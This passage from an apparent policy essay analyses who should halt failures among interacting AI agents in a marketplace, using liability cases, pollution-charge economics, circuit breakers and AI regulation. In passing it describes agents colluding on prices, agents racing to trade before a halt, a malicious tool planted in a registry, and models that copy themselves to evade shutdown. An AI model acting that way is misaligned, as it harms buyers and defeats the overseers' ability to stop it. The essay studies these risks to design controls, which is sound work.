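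Thompson was also suspicious of the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. An official who signs an order is not cleared of any part in it just because another official would have signed it. AI firms can make a similar excuse when rivals would take over their work if they paused. This may mean that a pause would not lower the risk, but it does not mean that a firm had no part in a harm its own agents helped to cause.

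In a 2014 article, Thompson suggested paying less attention to who caused a past failure and more to who is responsible for designing organisations that fail less often. This approach suits agents that interact across several firms. An investigator may never find out which of several thousand bids set off a cascade in a market, but could easily find out who decided to open the market without a way to halt it.

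### Four grounds for choosing who should act

Even if every firm should help organise a response, somebody has to do most of the work. There are at least four reasons to choose a particular party: it contributed to the harm, it profited from it, it can help most with the least burden to itself, or its role includes preventing such harms. People appeal to similar competing principles in debates about who should pay for climate change.

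In the table, the developer and deployer are separate firms. A user is someone, such as an office manager ordering paper, who gives a deployer's agent a task.

| Party | Contributed | Profited | Can help at least cost | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, if its model has a flaw that matters | From selling access to the model | Sometimes, if it supplies most of the agents | To make its model safe and fix it |
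| Deployer | Yes, if its agents start or spread the harm | A lot from collusion, little from a cascade | For its own agents only | To supervise the agents it runs |
| Operator | Yes, if its rules let the harm spread | From fees | Usually the best placed | To keep the marketplace working |
| User | Rarely | Rarely, and often loses | Can report problems | Limited |
| State | By allowing unsafe markets, at most | Hardly | Too slow for a cascade, but able to set rules beforehand | To protect the public |

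The four grounds for a duty to act most clearly identify the same party when sellers' pricing agents have drifted into collusion. The sellers run the agents, take the profit, are responsible for supervising the agents, and can often lower prices themselves.

In the wrong-price case, the grounds for a duty to act apply to different parties. Firm C contributed most because its agent made the mistake, and the other firms' agents spread it. The sellers profited because buyers overpaid them, but they may have done nothing wrong and have no way to stop the bidding. The operator is best placed to halt the agents, although it may have had little to do with the mistake. If an attacker plants a malicious tool in a registry, the attacker is to blame but can't be relied on to remove it.

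These conflicts are easier to handle if stopping the harm, paying for the response and answering for the harm afterwards are treated as separate duties. A cascade may last only minutes, so the ability to act matters most in deciding who should stop it. Contribution to the harm and profit from it matter more in deciding who should bear the cost. For example, the operator could halt the market, C could reimburse some of the losses, and the sellers could return what buyers overpaid. How much of this the law should require is a separate question.

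A duty that depended only on ability would also discourage firms from building safeguards. An operator could avoid the duty by never building a halt switch, and a careful firm that built good monitoring would take on more work than a careless one. Basing duties on roles as well helps to prevent this. A swimming pool's owner cannot escape the duty to rescue swimmers by not hiring a lifeguard. Similarly, an operator that invites thousands of agents to trade should build a way to stop them if it doesn't already have one.

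The operator could have a financial reason not to act. If it takes a percentage of every sale, it earns more while an error or collusion among sellers keeps prices high. Charging a flat fee or letting an outside auditor declare an emergency would reduce this conflict.

The moral half of premise 4 therefore looks false in a marketplace with an operator. It is harder to assess on the open internet, because agents there may have unknown owners and no operator. Reid and colleagues say that no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks there. Given its role, the state is the obvious party to create a responsible actor. But an open network crosses borders, so governments may also wait for one another to act.

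### What experts think

The largest recent survey on this question is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing 24 risks, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible). Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, and 109 listed risks from interacting agents among their areas of expertise.

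For nearly all the risks, the median rating was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose models and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. People who are affected by AI but don't use it usually received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that such people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

Saeri and colleagues highlight a disagreement over how much responsibility for risks between agents falls on infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data. One expert rated these providers highly responsible because much of the traffic between agents passes through servers, where providers could require authentication for sensitive requests. Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement mainly moral. It depends on how much weight someone gives to distant causes, so more data would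 not settle it.

The survey gives only limited guidance for the marketplace. Its definition of responsibility combined three of the four grounds (obligation, capability and causal influence) and left out profit. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate who could act, who should act and who would be pivotal. The survey also had no separate category for marketplace operators, who may be the most important party. The experts answered before the incidents of 2026, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be more worried about those risks than other experts are.

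Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, none of them may take it. This is a good reason to name one party for each task and a backup in case that party fails.

### What one firm still owes

If acting alone will not be enough, firm A still has at least three duties: to report what it knows, to be ready to halt its own agents, and to help build a joint response.

Reporting is the easiest duty to justify, because one report may be enough. In the volunteer problem, selfish firms all stayed silent about 32% of the time. If each firm counted everyone's losses, it would spend 4 to save 50 whenever it thought there was more than an 8% chance that nobody else would report. That cuts the chance that all five stay silent to about 4%. C has another reason to report that the price is wrong, because its agent caused the problem.

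A should also be able to stop its agents quickly, and should test this before an emergency. Otherwise it could not be one of the three firms that save the transmission line, even if it wanted to. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes interruptibility and traceable identity among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Traceability matters because other firms need to know whom to call. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an agent's good behavior does not assure the parties it deals with that a human will be accountable if a user tells it to break the law. Investigators traced the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI, but AI Frontiers warns that future attacks may be harder to trace, and recommends registered identities that link agents to a responsible legal person.

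Firm A can be ready to halt and still have little reason to stop useful work if its rivals are certain to carry on and the line will fail anyway. But once A knows that a price is wrong, it should stop bidding at that price even if nobody else does, because its bids mislead other firms' agents and dropping out makes the outbreak smaller.

The third duty requires more initiative. A can propose a halt rule, offer to sign it and take part in drills. If a competitor refuses, A has not necessarily failed, because Collins's duty requires reasonable steps, not success. But A should not give up after one refusal. It can ask the operator to make the halt a condition of trading, which does not require all five firms to agree.

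## What liability, charges and public powers can change

Firm A can propose a halt rule, but its competitors and the operator are free to refuse. The law could let courts make the firms pay for harm afterwards, let a government charge every firm for the total harm, or give someone the power to stop all the agents at once. Liability and charges give firms a reason to act, which weakens premise 3. A power to halt weakens premise 4 and makes it matter much less whether the firms are willing to halt.

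### Liability without a single identifiable cause

Someone who sues for damages normally has to show that the defendant caused the injury. Courts sometimes make an exception when this is impossible. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose shot it was. The court held both hunters liable for the whole loss unless one of them could prove he had not caused the injury.

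Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the full amount from any defendant, and a defendant that pays more than its share has to try to recover the excess from the others.

The leading case on larger groups is the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). It concerned DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer or precancerous growths many years later, when it was often impossible to find out which company had made their mothers' pills. About 200 companies had produced the drug from the same formula, but only five were before the court. The judges thought it unfair to treat the five like the two hunters, because the company responsible might well be one of the others.

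They created *market-share liability* instead. If the victim sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each company pays a share of the damages equal to its market share, unless it can prove that it did not make the pills in question. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the Supreme Court of California added that these companies do not have to cover the shares of companies that are bankrupt or missing from the case, so the victim bears that part of the loss.

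Suppose a failure among the five firms' agents costs an outside customer 50, and the firms have equal market shares.

| Situation | Joint and several liability | Market-share liability |
|---|---|---|
| All five firms can pay | The customer recovers 50, and each firm ends up paying 10 | The customer recovers 50, and each firm pays 10 |
| D and E are bankrupt | The customer recovers 50, and A, B and C end up paying about 16.7 each | The customer recovers 30, and A, B and C pay 10 each |
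| The customer can sue only A | A pays 50 | A pays 10, or nothing if 20% is not a "substantial" share |

Three of the seven judges in *Sindell* dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay although it very probably had nothing to do with the victim's injury. The majority answered that each company's payments would roughly match the harm its own pills had done. This is reasonable for a drug that injured hundreds or thousands of people, since the errors average out over many cases, but they can't average out when there is only a single cascade in a marketplace.

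### What liability does to the firms' incentives

Liability makes each of the five firms expect to pay 10 of a 50 loss that they might otherwise ignore because it falls on outsiders. If the harm can be averted only when three firms stop their agents, at a cost of 4 each, the firms still face the assurance problem, because a firm that stops alone spends 4 and still owes 10.

A small change in how courts measure market share could remove the assurance problem. One company left the *Sindell* case by showing that it had not made DES until after the plaintiff was born. By analogy, a firm could show that its agents had stopped before the failure and played no part in it. Firm A would then choose between spending 4 to stop and owing at least 10 if it carried on and the harm occurred. Stopping would be better even if A expected nobody else to stop. The same would hold for every other firm until three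 had stopped and the danger had passed. But if the court used each firm's share of the past year's trade, A would owe 10 whether it stopped or not, and the assurance problem would return.

This extends *Sindell*, and no court seems to have tried it. It would not help a firm whose agents had spread an error before they stopped. It could also reward a pointless pause, since A would escape liability even if its rivals took over all its work.

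Liability is less effective at getting a firm to make its agents safer while they keep trading. Safer agents leave A's market share at 20%, so A's liability falls by only a fifth of the damage it prevents. This is the free-riding problem described earlier.

### When every agent behaved as designed

Both forms of liability began with defendants who had allegedly done something wrong. The hunters were careless, and the DES plaintiffs alleged that the drug companies had failed to test the drug properly or warn of its dangers. In the marketplace, only C's agent made a mistake, and the others followed its bid as a competent human buyer might. Reid and colleagues write that some harms come from many individually reasonable actions, so a victim has no decisive contributor to sue.

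In the DES cases, too, one company had made the pills that each mother took, but nobody could identify it. In a cascade, investigators might have perfect logs and find that all five firms' agents contributed. Neither rule was designed for cases where several known firms' agents contributed to the harm.

The Supreme Court of California rejected both of the ways Judith Sindell's lawyers proposed to treat the drug companies as a group. One was "concert of action", which requires at least a tacit understanding to do wrong. The judges thought that companies relying on one another's tests and marketing methods were only following common industry practice. Agents copying one another's bids would probably not count as concert of action either.

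The other was industry-wide liability, which came from a 1972 case about children injured by blasting caps. Six manufacturers made up nearly the whole American industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association, so the 1972 court thought they might have jointly controlled the risk. The Californian judges considered this theory unsuitable for 200 drug companies. Five firms in one marketplace look more like the blasting-cap makers, especially if they have agreed on common safety rules. Unfortunately, a joint halt rule could therefore help a plaintiff argue that the firms controlled the risk together.

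A maker cannot rely entirely on the defence that its agent behaved as designed, because the design may be bad. Under *Brown*, Californian law can treat a product as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. A purchasing agent that follows its rivals' bids without comparing them with last month's invoices might fail such a test. Under *strict liability*, the maker must then pay even if it was careful. But *Brown* exempted prescription drugs from strict liability for their design, partly to keep useful drugs available and affordable, and AI developers would surely ask for a similar exemption.

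A court could also find each firm careless for having no working way to halt its agents. Each firm would use premise 2 as a defence, arguing that its own halt would not have prevented the loss. Courts often reject this defence when two fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. The defence is harder to reject when no firm's agents could have caused the failure alone. A legislature could avoid this difficulty by requiring every firm to have a tested halt and making any firm without one pay a share of the loss.

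### Charging each firm for the total harm

Environmental regulators face a similar problem when fertiliser from many farms pollutes a lake. They can measure the pollution in the lake but often cannot tell which farm it came from. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (working paper 1985, journal article 1988), the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed charging each farm based on the total pollution in the water, however much that farm contributed.

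In the simplest version, if *H* is the total harm, *H\** is a target and *t* is the damage from one unit of harm, each firm's bill is

*t* × (*H* − *H\**)

When the total is below the target, the charge is negative, so the firm receives money. Segerson also allowed for a fixed penalty whenever the total exceeds the target, either instead of this charge or in addition to it.

Suppose each of the five firms adds one unit of harm above the target, each unit causes 10 in damage, and a firm can prevent its own unit for 4. If A paid only a fifth of the damage, preventing its unit would save it only 2, so it would not spend the 4. Under Segerson's charge, preventing the unit cuts A's bill by the full 10, so A does it and is 6 better off. This is true whatever the other four do, so A does not need to trust them or know their plans.

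The charge works because the government does not try to make the payments add up to the damage.

| Units of harm above the target | Actual damage | Each firm's bill | Total the government collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The charge would appeal to a marketplace mainly because nobody has to inspect the agents. The operator could measure how much buyers overpaid in total without reading any firm's logs, and each firm could look for the cheapest way to reduce that total. The charge can also work when the outcome depends partly on chance. Rain can wash more fertiliser into a lake in one month than in another, but a farm still lowers its expected bill by using less.

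The charge is less decisive when harm is all or nothing. If three firms must stop to prevent a loss of 50, a firm that stops alone still spends 4 and is billed 50. But it now has 50 at stake instead of 10, so stopping is worthwhile if the chance that exactly two others will stop is above 8%, the same threshold as for a firm that counts everyone's losses. A fixed fine of 10 on every firm would be much weaker, because it would recreate the original assurance problem.

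### Laboratory tests of the charge

Researchers have tested such charges mostly on students playing polluters. Segerson's (2022) review of this work, *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, concludes that the results broadly agree with the theory. Charges that rise with the total harm tend to do better than fixed fines or rewards, which allow groups to settle on an outcome where nobody acts. Even when a group meets its target, some members often do less than their share.

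Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, compared several schemes in an experiment where the pollution also hurt the polluters. The charge alone was very efficient and reliable, and a group fine worked fairly well. But when the charge was combined with a subsidy for bringing pollution below the target, players ended up worse off overall than with no regulation.

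Communication between players made a large difference. In *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008), players who could not communicate produced close to the ideal amount of pollution, while those who could cut it far below that level. In *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2006), communication also led players to cut too much when a tax was combined with a subsidy. But it made fixed fines work better, which fits the assurance problem, where players mainly need to agree on who will act.

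These experiments are good evidence that people understand the incentive and respond to it. They are weaker evidence about companies, which can hire lawyers to contest what they owe or move their business elsewhere.

### Collusion, unfairness and over-collection

Cutting harm too far can be wasteful. Suppose removing one more unit of harm would cost 30, perhaps because the firms would have to give up useful trades. The unit does only 10 of damage, so it is better to leave it. But if it is above the target, each of the five firms pays 10 for it. Removing it would save them 50 together, a net gain of 20, so they have a reason to collude.

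The regulator can prevent this by setting the target at the level of harm that is not worth removing, and paying no subsidy below it. Firms that reach the target then owe nothing and gain nothing by going further. However, finding that level requires a lot of information. Hansen (1998), in *A Damage Based Tax Mechanism for Regulation of Non-Point Emissions*, points out that when damage does not rise in proportion to pollution, a regulator using Segerson's scheme has to know the polluters' costs. Hansen proposes a revised charge that does not require the regulator to know them.

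The charge can also be unfair. If A removes its own unit and the other four firms do nothing, A's bill falls from 50 to 40. A was right to act, but it spent 4 and still has to pay 40 for harm that its rivals caused. *On the Acceptability of the Ambient Tax Mechanism* warns that this sort of unfairness may create serious problems of acceptability for such charges. Segerson noted in 1985 that a farmer can escape the charge only by giving up farming, but a firm could move its purchasing agents to another marketplace in an afternoon.

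One way to reduce the burden is to divide the charge by the number of firms, so that the government collects only the actual damage. But A then saves only 2 by cutting a unit, the same as if it paid a fifth of the damage, so the firms have to cooperate. In an experiment on this version, reported in *Nonpoint source pollution*, players reduced their emissions when they could talk freely. Another proposal is to charge one firm chosen at random. A then has a one-in-five chance of saving 10, which is worth 2 on average, so this works only if firms are very averse to risk, which large companies probably are not.

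A government could also hold the charge in reserve. Segerson and Wu (2006) studied a voluntary approach in which polluters face the charge only if they fail to meet a standard by themselves. This may be the most useful version for AI firms, because the government would itself be making a kind of if-then commitment. The five firms could design their own halt rule and would owe nothing as long as it worked.

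Charges seem best suited to harms that are frequent, measurable and fairly small, such as agents crowding a shared service. They could also make price collusion unprofitable, but setting them would require an estimate of competitive prices. Researchers can calculate those prices in an experiment, but an operator would have to guess, and might charge sellers for price increases caused by a real shortage. For a catastrophe, the charge could far exceed what a firm is able to pay, so threatening a larger one would not deter the firm further.

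### Who can order a halt

Liability and charges can encourage firms to prepare for a fast cascade, but both take effect after the damage, so stopping a cascade in progress requires someone who can act within minutes.

A marketplace operator can usually do this within its own marketplace. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that detects matching price rises and automatically suspends the sellers' agents involved. They also suggest milder measures that work before anyone declares an emergency, such as a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, or a cooling-off period before trades become final. If firms can still cancel their purchases, a wrong price does less damage and the operator has less need to stop all trading.

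No single operator can halt a failure that spreads through several marketplaces, tool registries and identity services, although most of the necessary methods exist. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw a bad release, and computer emergency teams coordinate responses to security flaws. According to Reid and colleagues, nobody has connected these methods across platforms, no standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the disruption caused by a wide halt.

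A halt disrupts other people's plans, so an operator that orders one may face legal claims. An operator can reserve the right to halt in its terms of service, which should protect it against many complaints from its own users. But if a registry withdraws a tool because a marketplace has raised an alarm, some of the registry's other customers, who never agreed to this, may sue for lost business. A law could protect operators that follow a published halt rule in good faith, while leaving them liable for halts they order carelessly or for their own gain.

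Regulators can arrange a common halt in advance, as they have in financial markets. Under rules that the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved, all American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls by 7% from the previous day's close, except late in the day. Each exchange knows that the others will stop too, so it doesn't risk losing traders to a rival that stays open. Under a similar rule for agents, operators would stop their own agents and the regulator would make sure that every operator did so.

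### What current rules allow

The European Union has come closest to covering interactions between agents. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) calls the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks from such interactions. The code explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which is for developers of the most capable models, lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies that can create risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the act binds developers whether or not they sign.

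Signatories promise to file a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days of learning of it, depending on the kind of harm. The act also allows the European Commission to request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it, and to fine a developer that does not comply. National authorities have comparable powers over individual AI systems. Each of these measures applies to one model or system at a time. The Commission could presumably send the same request to five developers, but the act does not create an emergency order that covers several firms at once.

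California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents mainly in terms of deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that escape or deceive their developers, so a wrong price among purchasing agents would normally not count. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but SB 53 gives no official the power to halt any firm's agents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and is also aimed at large developers.

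These rules could help regulators learn from failures between agents, though each developer would report only the part of a failure it saw. The rules do not cover companies in their role as marketplace operators, and even a 24-hour reporting deadline is far too long to help stop a cascade that lasts minutes.

International agreement is at an earlier stage. In 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries listed priorities for AI safety research after a meeting in Singapore. They want better ways to monitor groups of deployed agents, so that defenders can detect and shut down coordinated misuse. They conclude that no single actor can make agents reliable and secure. But they describe the list as a scientific consensus on research, not a policy document, so it gives nobody a duty or power to act.

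Premise 4 is therefore too strong for a single marketplace, where the operator can suspend the agents, but it is close to true for failures that cross several platforms, at least under these rules.

### The cost of a wrong halt

A power to stop everyone's agents will sometimes be used on a false alarm. If an hour's halt costs each of the five firms 4, or 20 in total, and prevents a loss of 50 when the alarm is real, it is worthwhile only if the chance of a real alarm is above 40%. A ten-minute halt that the operator extends only after confirming the problem is worthwhile if that chance is above about 10%, by the same calculation as for the marketplace clause.

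Even getting 10% of alarms to be real may be hard. Suppose a serious cascade happens on one day in 1,000 and the monitor always catches it, but also gives a false alarm on one day in 100. Only about one alarm in 11, or 9%, is real. At that rate, a short halt would on average prevent about as much loss as it causes, and an hour-long halt would cause more than it prevents. These figures leave out the effects on people who depend on the firms, such as patients whose hospital is waiting for supplies.

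A halt can also cause the rush it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if prices fell 7%. Regulators suspended it after it closed the markets twice in the first week. Many observers thought that investors had hurried to sell before the markets closed. Segerson describes a similar risk under shared catch limits, where the whole fishery closes once the fleet reaches its limit and boats may race to catch as much as they can first. AI agents could learn to do the same within seconds. The operator could slow trading gradually as the danger approached, or make the exact moment of a halt slightly unpredictable, though that would make it harder for firms to know when their own promises applied.

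### Concentrated power

Anyone who can stop every agent in a market can also stop them for bad reasons. A government might claim an emergency as a pretext to silence agents that work for its critics, and an operator might halt trade when prices move against its own business. The shutdown mechanism would also attract hackers, who could do a lot of damage by triggering it.

The risk of abuse is a good reason to limit the power to halt agents, but a weak reason to have no such power, because large operators can already suspend agents on their own terms. A law could separate the right to start a halt from the right to prolong it. For example, the operator could be allowed to stop trading for ten minutes under a published rule, but need a regulator's approval for anything longer. The law could also require a public report on every halt. These measures would make abuse easier to see, though they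 would not stop a determined government.

### National borders

Courts and regulators can reach only some of the firms. The judges in *Sindell* accepted that many of the companies that made DES were probably out of business or beyond the reach of Californian courts. In a failure involving AI agents, the victims' country may have no power over most of the firms that caused it.

Suppose a shared service fails if at least half of all agents stay active, and firms within the EU's reach run 40% of them. An EU order to stop would leave 60% active and would not prevent the failure by itself, so the EU would be in firm A's position. If the order could also reach another 15% of agents, run elsewhere by owners who sell to European customers, only 45% would stay active and the service would not fail. A country that hosts the main marketplace or payment service may therefore be able to do more than one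 that is home to the largest developers.

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz suggest learning from shipping, where ships cross many jurisdictions but broadcast their identity, position and speed, and follow international rules for avoiding collisions. The comparison is useful for identifying agents, but ships, unlike agents, move slowly and are hard to copy. Governments, like the firms, would need to agree beforehand on the conditions for a halt.

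### Open models and agents without a known owner

An order to withdraw a model achieves little once its weights are public. The experts who met in Singapore estimate that open models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Many agents that cause trouble in future could therefore run on models that no developer controls.

The law may still reach the person who runs an agent, but liability works badly when nobody can find them. Under market-share liability, the victim bears the missing owner's share of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the firms that identified themselves pay the share of those that did not. A charge has the same weakness, because the government cannot bill an owner it cannot find. A market operator could require a deposit from every agent before it trades and deduct the charge from it. The deposit would also make it harder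 for a firm to leave without paying.

These agents are easier to halt if the power to halt them applies to the marketplaces and other services they use. An agent on an open model may need a marketplace to find sellers, a payment service to pay them and a cloud company to supply its computing power. Any of these can cut the agent off without the developer's help. That would be enough to halt the agents in the five-firm marketplace, even if they all ran on open models.

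It would not be enough for agents that run on their owners' machines and deal directly with one another. For these, Reid and colleagues can suggest only precautions that the organisation running an agent takes in advance, such as limiting its spending and the number of copies it can make, or using a model that is not capable enough to copy itself and evade shutdown. These precautions are voluntary, and the least careful owners are the least likely to take them.
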